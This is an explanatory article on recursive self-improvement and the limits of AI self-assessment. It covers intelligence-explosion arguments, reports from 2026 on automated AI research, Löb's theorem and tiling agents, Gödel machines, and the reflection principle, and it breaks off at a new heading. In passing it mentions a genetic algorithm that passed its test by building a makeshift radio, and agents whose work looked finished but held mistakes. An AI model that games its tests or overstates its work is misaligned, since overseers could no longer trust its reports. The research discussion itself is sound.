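# Epistemic limits and self-assessment in AI systems capable of recursive self-improvement

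## What is recursive self-improvement, and what must a system know about itself to do it?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself, including its ability to make further improvements. The system might be a program that rewrites its own code, or a model that helps to design and train its replacement. The successor is the modified or newly trained system that results from an accepted change. Some changes make a system worse, so the process needs a way to tell good changes from bad, and a system that runs the process alone has to do this itself. Self-assessment is a system's judgement of its own answers, abilities, reasoning or proposed changes. An epistemic limit is a bound on what a system can know or justifiably believe, here mostly about itself.

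### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

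Many have since questioned whether an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as Yudkowsky noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good's premises support a first improvement, but an explosion needs a long series of them. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Nobody knows the corresponding number for intelligence used to create more intelligence.

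Good's argument also does not explain how the machine would know that a new design is better. Judging designs is an intellectual activity, so by definition the machine does it better than people do. But it could still often be wrong about designs more advanced than itself.

### Modifying, improving, and improving the improver

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) distinguished three levels at which software can change itself. The lowest is self-modification, as when a computer virus rewrites its code to escape detection but still does the same thing. The next is weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better within a fixed method. The usual example is a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions against a set measure of fitness, and its gains shrink once it has found the easy ones. The highest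 is recursive or strong self-improvement. Only a system at this level improves its own ability to improve, so that it can replace its original method, and do so more than once.

A system can modify itself without reaching that highest level. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero. Adding hardware is not enough either. A system that buys more memory runs better but doesn't get better at improving itself, whereas one that engineers a faster kind of memory might.

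*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) turns the distinction between better behaviour and a better improver into a set of experiments. If a learner changes and its score rises, that shows only that its behaviour has improved. Recursion concerns the improver, the part that reads records of failures and writes a procedure for repairing them. Two results would count as evidence of recursion, both measured on failures that are new to the improver. First, the improver must write better procedures after some experience of repairs than it did before. Second, when it uses that experience to revise itself, the revised improver must outperform both the unrevised one and a version revised without the experience. All comparisons use equal budgets, so that gains from extra computing power are not mistaken for a better method.

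Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) concluded in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no deployed system has convincingly reached Yampolskiy's third level. Research prototypes have come closer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one, Hyperagents, in which the component that improves the agent can itself be edited.

Whether a system has improved itself depends on what counts as "better". Yampolskiy reports a formal definition by Matt Mahoney, in which a self-improving program starts an endless sequence of programs, each writing a successor that is better than itself at a goal G. The definition assumes that G is given. A real system has only some procedure that scores its work, so *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as producing a version that is better according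 to some evaluator. The evaluator might be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a person, or the system's own opinion. The survey ranks these signals by strength, with formal verifiers at the top and a system's unaided opinion of itself at the bottom.

### One turn of the cycle

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. It repairs faulty software, and it can also edit the instructions and tools it works with.

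The cycle starts with a proposal. The agent reviews its past repairs, decides that many failed because it submitted them without running the project's tests, and drafts a new instruction to run the tests first. To do this, it must judge which repairs were wrong and why. If they failed because it misread the bug reports, the new instruction addresses the wrong problem.

Next, the agent predicts the effect of the change. Suppose it expects its success rate to rise from 60% to 70%. This prediction covers how a version of itself that has not yet run will behave on tasks it has not yet seen, including any side effects. For example, running the tests takes time, so the agent may now run out of time on large projects. Yampolskiy considered such trade-offs unavoidable in general-purpose software, where a change that helps at chess may hurt at poker.

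In the trial that follows, the old version solves 60 of 100 tasks and the new version solves 66 of another 100. These measured scores may differ from the true scores, which are how good each version really is. With samples this small, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the measured scores by about 7 points. So the agent has to judge whether the gain is a real improvement or noise. It also has to judge whether the tasks resemble the work that matters.

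An acceptance test then determines whether the change is adopted. Whether any such test can be fully trusted is a hard question. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, accepts a rewrite only with a formal proof that it is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a working system named after it, relies on trials instead. It keeps an archive of varied agents so that promising changes can be developed along several lines at once.

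The cycle then repeats, except that the successor now does the judging. In this example, a bad decision does limited harm because the software tests stay the same however the agent changes itself. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement. In what they call open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, and no fixed outside standard remains. Nearly all the papers they surveyed concern bounded self-refinement.

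The agent has by now assessed four things: an answer (whether this repair is correct), a method of reasoning (whether repairs made this way generally hold up), a proposed change, and a successor. Each requires different evidence. The agent can often check a single answer on the spot, but it can judge a method only over many answers. Assessing a proposed change means comparing the current system with one that does not exist yet. A successor may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody intended, and if it is more capable, the predecessor may be unable to check some of its work. A good record with answers is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about successors, of which there are few to learn from.

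### Calibration and discrimination

A system's self-assessment can be well calibrated and still have no discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks, says each time that it is 80% sure of success, and succeeds on 80. Its calibration is perfect, but because it gives every task the same confidence, its estimates don't help anyone find the 20 failures.

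A second system also succeeds on 80 of the 100 tasks. It assigns 95% confidence to every task it gets right and 55% to every task it gets wrong. Its calibration is poor, because the tasks marked 55% never succeed, but its discrimination is perfect, so discarding every task marked below 70% leaves exactly the 80 successes. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. The first system scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second scores 1.

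Suppose the 100 tasks are 100 proposed changes, 80 of which are real improvements. If the first system has only its own confidence to go on, it can adopt all of them, including the 20 that do harm or nothing, or adopt none, because it lacks the discrimination needed to tell the improvements from the rest.

Calibration also matters when a system decides whether to gather more evidence. Suppose carefully testing a change means a loss of 1 unit, and adopting a bad change means a loss of 10. Testing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the change is bad exceeds 10%. A system that is 95% confident in a change, when the true probability that it is good is 80%, will estimate a 5% chance that it is bad and skip the test, although the expected loss from skipping it is 2 units. An overconfident system therefore tests too little, which gives it fewer chances to detect its overconfidence.

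### How much of the loop AI runs in late 2026

Parts of this cycle are now routine at the leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and excludes experimental scripts. Anthropic adds that people still choose the goals.

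OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

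OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Infobae also reports that OpenAI researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working ideas out in conversation with the company's coding agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. Such mistakes are a failure of self-assessment as much as of skill, at least when the agent itself presented the work as done.

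People still do the steps that require the most judgement. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found that no leading company reports systematically on how much of its research it has automated, so undisclosed systems may do more. Early trials of agents on open-ended research, such as those in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also suggest that people are still needed for these steps.

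### Where the "self" ends

Whether any of this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, which differs between companies. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says this has not happened. OpenAI uses it to mean AI accelerating the development of future AI systems, which seems to be under way, judging by OpenAI's own figures.

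The disagreement is partly about what counts as the "self". Yampolskiy would not call it self-improvement when human scientists build better AI with better tools, because the scientists themselves do not change; at most, it is an indirect form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a wider view, in which the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, provided that each cycle's gains add to the capacity for the next. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is sceptical of the whole picture, arguing that something has to supply the signal that steers the loop and that present models cannot supply equally good signals for every part of their own working. In the earliest writing on the subject, Good (1962) remarked that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of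 definition whether they were one machine or many.

Where we draw the boundary of a system determines which checks on its work are external, meaning that they provide evidence that does not depend on the system's own judgement. An engineer's review of code written by a model is an external check if the system is the model, but self-assessment if the system is the whole company. Wherever the boundary is drawn, it seems better to ask whether the checker is likely to make the same mistakes as the author.

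At Anthropic, for example, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code, most of which Claude wrote. Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. But it describes those bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many of Claude's own mistakes a second Claude would catch.

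## Can a system prove that its own reasoning is sound?

A second copy of Claude may miss the mistakes that the first copy made, because they reason in similar ways. A formal proof looks like a better safeguard. Each step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a short program can check the whole proof, even if its author is unreliable. A cautious system might therefore adopt a change to itself only when it has a proof that the change is an improvement.

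Everything then depends on whether the proof system is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. No consistent proof system that can do a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own soundness. Two theorems show why, and they also make it hard for a system to approve a successor as capable as itself.

### Gödel's second theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deducing further sentences from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for addition, multiplication and proof by induction on the whole numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers. A claim about what PA proves then becomes a claim about numbers, which PA itself can express.

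For a theory T, let □A be the sentence, in T's own language, that expresses "T proves A". Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as "0 is not equal to 0". A theory is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, so the sentence ¬□⊥ ("T does not prove a contradiction") expresses T's consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is then:

**If T is consistent, T does not prove ¬□⊥.**

The theorem assumes that a program can recognise T's axioms, and that T has enough arithmetic to satisfy three conditions. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives them as follows, for any sentences A and B:

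- Condition 1: if T proves A, then T proves □A. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify that it is correct.
- Condition 2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Joining a proof of "if A then B" to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
- Condition 3: T proves □A → □□A. This is condition 1 again, now as something that T proves about itself.

PA meets all three. Logicians have built weaker systems that prove their own consistency, but those systems cannot prove that any two numbers have a product.

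A consistent theory can still be unsound. For example, someone could add to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The axiom is false, but the enlarged theory is consistent because PA cannot refute the axiom. Soundness is therefore stronger than consistency, so a theory that cannot prove its consistency cannot prove its soundness either. A theory's proof of its own consistency would also be poor evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its consistency.

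### Löb's theorem

T might still be able to prove its soundness for particular sentences. For a sentence A, this means proving □A → A: if T proves A, then A is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little T can do here:

**If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.**

By Löb's theorem, T can prove □A → A (if T proves A, then A is true) only when it already proves A. If T proved □A → A for every sentence of the form "this rewrite is safe", it would therefore prove that every rewrite is safe, including one that erases the whole system.

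*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares Löb's proof to Curry's paradox, which seems to prove that Santa Claus is real. Let S be the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa is real." Suppose S is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa is real. This shows only that if S is true, Santa is real. But that is exactly what S asserts, so S is true, and therefore Santa is real. The paradox depends on a sentence that refers to its own truth, which arithmetic cannot express. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", which arithmetic can express.

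Suppose that T proves □A → A. The argument that T also proves A has seven steps.

1. Gödel's coding allows the construction of a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if T proves S, then A". In symbols, T proves S ↔ (□S → A).
2. In particular, T proves S → (□S → A). By condition 1, T also proves that this sentence has a proof. Applying condition 2 twice gives □S → (□□S → □A).
3. By condition 3, T proves □S → □□S. Combined with step 2, this gives □S → □A.
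4. By assumption, T proves □A → A. Joining this to step 3 gives □S → A.
5. By step 1, S is equivalent to □S → A, which T has just proved. So T proves S.
6. By condition 1, T proves □S.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves A.

Gödel's second theorem follows when A is the contradiction ⊥. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves ⊥.

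Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources, so the difficulty remains for real programs, which cannot search for proofs forever. Critch also used the result to show that two programs that each look for a proof that the other will cooperate can end up cooperating, even when their code is quite different.

### A parent that acts only on proof

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-improvement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs can be a tiling agent, one that approves the construction of agents much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

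Suppose a parent performs an action only if it has a proof, in theory T, that the action is safe. It could build a successor that uses the same rule and theory but might be faster or know more about the world. Before building it, the parent must prove that doing so is safe.

The parent can inspect the successor's code and prove that the successor never acts without a proof of safety. For every action b:

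takes(b) → □safe(b)

What the parent needs is a guarantee about the actions themselves:

takes(b) → safe(b)

To get from the first line to the second, the parent needs □safe(b) → safe(b) for every action b the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions it already proves safe. So the parent cannot approve a successor as careful as itself, even though nothing is wrong with the successor. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also arises when the "successor" is the same agent tomorrow, which will act on proofs it has not yet found today.

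The obstacle concerns proofs the parent has not seen. If the successor provides a proof that action b is safe, the parent can check it and accept the conclusion, since T now proves safe(b) outright. The parent could insist on seeing every proof before the successor acts, but then the successor could never work alone. It could instead prove each of the successor's future actions safe in advance.

An agent cannot go through a smarter successor's actions in advance, because if it could predict them in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. It must instead reason about the successor in abstract terms. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The Arbital encyclopedia article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against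 Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to think that it would play to win.

For a formal agent, the principle means that the parent can reason about its successor's actions only through general statements, such as "every action the successor takes is safe". Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the parent doesn't know the successor's exact observations or internal states either. This rules out the usual model of rational choice, in which an agent works out the consequences of each option and picks the best, because the parent would have to work out everything its successor would do. Fallenstein and Soares therefore turned to agents that reason by formal proof, which can establish a general statement without examining every case. Kumar (2017) pointed out that an agent that has to rely on a more powerful peer faces the same problem.

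Testing a successor is an alternative to proving that its reasoning is sound, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that good behaviour in tests is not enough when the system is smarter than its testers. They cited an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The design passed the test but would have failed in a room without computers. The experiment shows that tests can mislead, but not that proofs would do better. A proof about a circuit also relies on a description of its surroundings, and it would have missed the same fault if that description left out the nearby computers.

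### Successors with ever weaker logics

A parent agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA), and let T₁ be PA together with axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true. T₁ is stronger than PA, and an agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in PA. T₂ adds the soundness of T₁ in the same way, and so on. If a theory in the series is sound, so is the next one.

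An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can build a successor that uses T₉₉, which can build one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred generations the successor uses PA, and an agent that uses PA cannot approve any successor that acts on proofs in PA. Yudkowsky compared this to a telomere, the cap on the end of a chromosome that gets shorter each time the cell divides.

Starting at a higher level only postpones the problem. A theory that combines all of T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on can approve a successor at any of these levels, but the parent has to choose one. If it chooses level one million, a million generations remain. Logicians can extend the series beyond this combined theory, but any descent through the levels still ends after finitely many steps.

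A long supply of generations might be enough in practice, since a million large improvements would be more than anyone could use. A more serious objection is that the logic gets weaker as the system improves. The last agent may be enormously faster than the first and know far more, but it cannot prove some true statements that the first could. People don't seem to lose confidence in their mathematics each time they learn something, so the model may be missing something.

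### A guarded chain of theories

One way to avoid running out is to build a descending chain of theories that never ends. The parent's theory is now numbered T₀, and its first successor's is T₁. The construction uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which nearly all mathematicians think are consistent. A program can list every proof in ZFC, one after another. The guard at stage n is the statement that none of the first n proofs ends in a contradiction.

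The theory Tₙ is PA plus the axiom that if the guard at stage n holds, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. For any particular n, PA can prove the guard by checking the first n proofs. So T₀ proves that T₁ is sound, T₁ proves that T₂ is sound, and so on without end, with each theory weaker than the one before it.

If ZFC is consistent, so is every theory in the chain. To see why, first suppose that ZFC had a contradiction, which first appeared at stage k. From stage k onwards the guard would fail and the extra axiom would have no effect, leaving plain PA. The theory at stage k − 1 would then be PA plus the true statement that the next theory is sound, so it would be sound too, and the same reasoning works back to T₀. This argument works within ZFC, so ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent". Now suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC would prove that, and would therefore prove its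 own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem a consistent ZFC cannot do. The same argument applies to every other theory in the chain.

But this argument establishes only consistency, and the theories are in fact unsound. Suppose the agents' goal is for one of them to press a button eventually. Each agent can press it or build a successor with the same goal. The first agent reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed. T₀ proves that the successor's theory is sound, so the first agent concludes that the button will get pressed and leaves the job to its successor. Every later agent reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed, even though each agent has a valid proof that it will be.

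This is the procrastination paradox. It does not produce a contradiction, because none of the theories can prove that the guard holds at every stage. From the agents' point of view, the chain might still end, and the last agent, unable to trust a successor, would press the button itself. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes the same two dangers in a formal model, where naive designs either put off an important task forever or fail to justify even obviously safe rewrites.

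### A parameter that falls by one

Another approach, known as parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) to the language of arithmetic. κ stands for a whole number, but no axiom specifies which one. The theory T_κ has this additional axiom for every sentence φ:

If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ is true when κ − 1 replaces κ.

Suppose each agent acts only if it has a proof that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps. The successor starts one step after the parent, so its proof covers the κ steps after that. The axiom lets the parent conclude that nothing bad will happen in κ − 1 of those steps. The parent has directly proved that its own step is safe, which makes κ safe steps in total. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory.

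Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, because T_κ never proves □φ → φ outright for every φ. The axiom applies only when κ is above 0, and its conclusion is about κ − 1. The theory is also sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the new axiom has no effect. When κ is 1, the axiom implies only that whatever T_κ proves is true for κ = 0, which is correct. The same argument extends by induction to every larger κ.

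According to a comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ and can always build another agent like itself. This means κ is not a supply of trust that runs out after enough generations.

Such an agent is limited in the goals it can pursue. It can prove that nothing bad will happen for κ steps, but not that nothing bad will ever happen. Someone outside the system who accepts that T_κ is sound can draw the stronger conclusion, because the proof holds for every value of κ. Goals that require something to happen are even more limited. If the agent must prove that someone will press the button within κ steps, it has to allow for κ being 0, so it must press the button immediately, even when waiting would be wiser.

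### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine a decade before the work on tiling agents. The machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's entire initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which measures how well the machine is doing. It generates possible rewrites, each paired with a candidate proof. When it finds a valid proof that a rewrite will increase utility, the machine carries out the rewrite.

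The machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber adds that the machine can be designed so that every rewrite is globally optimal, even one that destroys the proof searcher. This requires a proof that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search, since a rewrite found later might help more.

The guarantee is only as good as the axioms. If the axioms describe memory chips that never fail, a proof does not cover chip failures. If the utility function rewards the wrong thing, the machine will prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. The guarantee also depends on the machine's logic being sound, which the machine never proves. Its initial code instructs it to act on any suitable proof it finds. Schmidhuber's claim that the machine can find the best possible speed-ups holds only if their usefulness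 can be proved.

Löb's theorem matters for that last condition. Consider a rewrite that makes the proof searcher twice as fast. The obvious justification is that a faster searcher will find more good rewrites. But to prove this, the machine has to show that the rewrites the new searcher adopts will be good, given only that the new searcher will have proofs of their benefit. This is the same problem the parent faced, so the obvious justification is unavailable. The machine may still improve its searcher if there is some other proof that the faster version is better.

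Rewrites that only improve the problem-solving program avoid the difficulty, as long as nothing they do depends on proofs found later. For example, a faster sorting routine needs only a proof about sorting. The machine can therefore justify ordinary improvements more easily than those that make it better at improving itself. It can still approve a searcher that uses a weaker logic, with the drawback already described.

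### Holding a logic sound without proving it

People use mathematics with confidence even though they cannot prove from within it that it is sound. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an artificial agent can do the same. The post treats soundness as a relation between a logic and the world. The logic's symbols have no meaning until something connects them to objects, and that connection can be faulty. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling, for example, may reason flawlessly and still reach wrong conclusions about a game. No proof inside the logic can rule out a faulty connection, so an agent must assume from outside the logic that it is sound, and test that assumption against experience. The post argues that the agent can then extend the assumption to proofs by any other agent that uses the same logic, which removes the Löbian obstacle.

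Abram Demski, who has worked on tiling agents for years, disagreed in the comments. Let L be the logic, and let L′ be L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent that reasons with L′ can trust one that acts on proofs in L, but it still can't trust another agent that reasons with L′. Adding the belief "L, together with this belief, is sound" makes the system inconsistent if it contains enough arithmetic. Demski also asked what the agent would do differently. If the belief doesn't affect its decisions, the agent behaves exactly like those that run into the obstacle.

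The author answered that both agents could hold the additional belief but accept only proofs in L. That works for one generation. The parent uses its belief in L to approve the successor, and the successor acts on proofs in L. But the successor may want to build its own successor. If it can use only L to decide, it cannot justify building one. If it can use L′, then the parent's belief in L was not enough to justify trusting it. Demski later wrote that he had been too stubborn in insisting on one definition of trust. The author is surely right that an agent can use a sound logic well without proving it sound. Still, the post does not describe an agent that can justify a long series of successors, which recursive self-improvement requires.

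Another option is for the parent to approve any successor that provably follows the same rule as the parent, even if the parent cannot prove that the rule is safe. The parent only has to show that the successor acts on proofs in T and will demand the same of its own successors. This relies on the designers' confidence in T instead of a proof that T is sound. But no successor can adopt a stronger logic, and if T has a flaw, every generation inherits it.

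### What the theorem means for language models

Löb's theorem applies to formal theories, each consisting of a fixed set of axioms and everything that follows from them. A language model's answers do not have this structure. A model may accept two statements and reject an obvious consequence of them, or answer the same question differently on different days. The theorem therefore does not prevent a model from correctly judging that its answers in some subject are usually right, but it also gives no reason to believe such a judgement.

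Fallenstein and Soares acknowledged from the start that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because these seemed the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, and they hoped the results would carry over to more realistic systems. Some later work has moved away from proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch initial tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

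The theorem becomes relevant again when a language model relies on formal proof. For example, Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifications should carry proofs. A fixed program can avoid the Löbian obstacle by checking each proof before the system adopts a change. The difficulty begins when the system tries to replace this checker. If the new checker is faster but uses the same logic, it is enough to prove that it accepts only what the old one would accept. If it uses a stronger logic, the old logic cannot in general prove that the additional theorems are true, so someone has to accept the stronger logic on other grounds.

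## Can a system have good reason to trust itself without a proof?

Most trust rests on something weaker than proof. People trust a thermometer because its readings have agreed with those of other thermometers, and they trust it more as the agreement continues. A system that cannot prove its logic sound might likewise be 99% confident that its next conclusion is correct. Self-trust is a reasoner's belief that its present and future conclusions are reliable. Philosophers and mathematicians have worked out a good deal about how much self-trust a reasoner can have without contradicting itself, but it is harder to say what would justify that trust.

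### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule connecting a person's beliefs today with the beliefs they expect to have later. Let P₀(A) be the probability that someone now gives to a claim A, and let Pₜ(A) be the probability they will give it at a later time t. The reflection principle is:

**P₀(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r**

The bar means "given that". If a doctor supposes that tomorrow she will be 90% sure of a diagnosis, then on that supposition she should be 90% sure of it today. She treats her later self as an expert who knows everything she knows now and more.

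Usually she can't tell what she will think tomorrow. Suppose she sees a 60% chance that a test will leave her 90% sure and a 40% chance that it will leave her 15% sure. Her probability today should be the average of the two, weighted by their chances, which is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 60%. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) derives this rule from the principle. If she is only 50% sure today, she already expects to become more confident, and she has no reason to wait for the test before raising her probability.

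Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives the general recipe, illustrated here with simple numbers. A man thinks there is an even chance that he will later give A a probability of 80%, but that A would still be only 50% likely if he did. A bookmaker gives him 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, but the sale is cancelled unless his probability for A reaches 80%. If it does, the bookmaker sells the ticket back for 80 cents, which the man now considers fair, and makes 30 cents whether or not A is true. At the start, the bookmaker also bets him 15 cents at even odds that his probability will not reach 80%, so the man loses 15 cents in either case.

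The principle constrains only what a person believes at one time, including what they believe about their later beliefs. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) stresses that the principle is not a recipe for setting probabilities. Tomorrow the doctor may notice something she had never considered, reanalyse the case and reach a probability she did not foresee, without being incoherent.

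### Foreseeing worse judgement

The later self is not always an expert. In an example from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. A woman about to take it knows how confident she will be, so by the reflection principle she should be 99% sure already. Ordinary forgetting causes the same problem in an example from William Talbott. A man eating spaghetti knows that he will one day forget this dinner and give it a 10% chance of having been spaghetti, because he eats spaghetti one night in ten. By the same principle, he should lower his probability to 10% now, with the plate in front of him.

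Other critics cited Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. Van Fraassen (1995) answered them with a more general version of the principle, in which a reasoner's current probability for a claim must lie within the range of probabilities it might later hold. According to *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, this version holds for a reasoner that always knows the time, forgets nothing and changes its beliefs only by conditioning, which means that when it learns some evidence, it adopts the probabilities it had already assigned on the supposition that the evidence was true. The general version fails for a reasoner that foresees forgetting.

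Briggs concluded that the original principle binds only those who are certain that they will condition on true evidence. Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so Briggs added a correction:

**P₀(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r − D**

D is the amount by which the person expects the later probability r to exceed what the evidence will support. For the woman who takes LSQ, D cancels the drug's effect entirely, and she learns nothing about whether she can fly from knowing how confident she will be. The correction is smaller when the doubt is smaller, as with a persuasive magician imagined by Patrick Maher, who announces how a fair coin landed and always convinces his listener completely. The listener is now 90% sure that the magician will know the result rather than guess. If she supposes that he will convince her of heads, she should give heads 95% today, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of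 the 10% chance that he is guessing. Her later probability will be 100%, so D is 5 percentage points.

A fallible reasoner can still satisfy the original principle. In *Reflections on reflection*, Green and Hitchcock (1994) defended the principle as less counterintuitive than it looks. Briggs describes their model reasoner, Rational Joe, who knows that he sometimes misjudges evidence but expects to overrate it as often as he underrates it, so his D is zero. Most people, unlike Joe, know that they make errors that lean one way.

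The bookmaker can still take money from anyone who needs a correction. Briggs replied that these losses show self-doubt rather than incoherence. Tomorrow the woman who takes LSQ will accept foolish bets that she can fly, and believing today that she can fly would not make those bets any less foolish.

### When a system rewrites itself

A system that rewrites itself has the same reason for doubt. Its beliefs may later change because it has learned something, but they may also change without any new evidence, because the rewrite altered how it weighs evidence.

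Briggs gives a human parallel. An agnostic is thinking of studying at a university where every professor holds that people may choose what to believe, and expects to leave 90% sure that God exists. That expectation should raise the agnostic's probability now if the university teaches students to notice evidence they had been missing, but not if it only lowers their standards. An AI system's rewrite of itself can do either or both, and the later system might report the same confidence in every case.

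Even a modest doubt about a rewrite can call for a large correction. Suppose a system is about to replace the component it uses to evaluate new training methods. It assigns an 80% probability to the new component working properly and a 20% probability to it being faulty, in which case the component would give every method a 95% chance of success. The system currently gives one particular method a 50% chance, and it estimates that a working component has a 25% chance of rating this method at 95%. The probability of getting a 95% rating from a working component is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the probability of getting one from a faulty component is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. These are equal, so a 95% rating should raise the system's probability that the component is faulty from 20% to 50%. The system should therefore average the 95% rating with its original 50% estimate, which gives the method a 72.5% chance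 of success.

The system could make this calculation only because it had information on how often such components fail and what they do when they fail. Briggs's formula follows from the axioms of probability alone, so it is true for any value of D and does not supply that information. The system has to estimate D from something else, such as a record of earlier rewrites.

Too little self-trust is also a problem, because it can prevent a system from getting the evidence that would justify more. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes an agent that wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, so its best plan is to swim there. But once in the water it could choose to sink instead, and it is not certain that it will follow its plan. If it doubts itself enough, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum. If its designers made it assume that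 it always follows its plans, it could not reason about situations in which it won't, such as when a robot enters a radioactive room and the radiation flips bits in its memory. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with nearly complete self-trust acts nearly as well as possible, but has since marked it as broken.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

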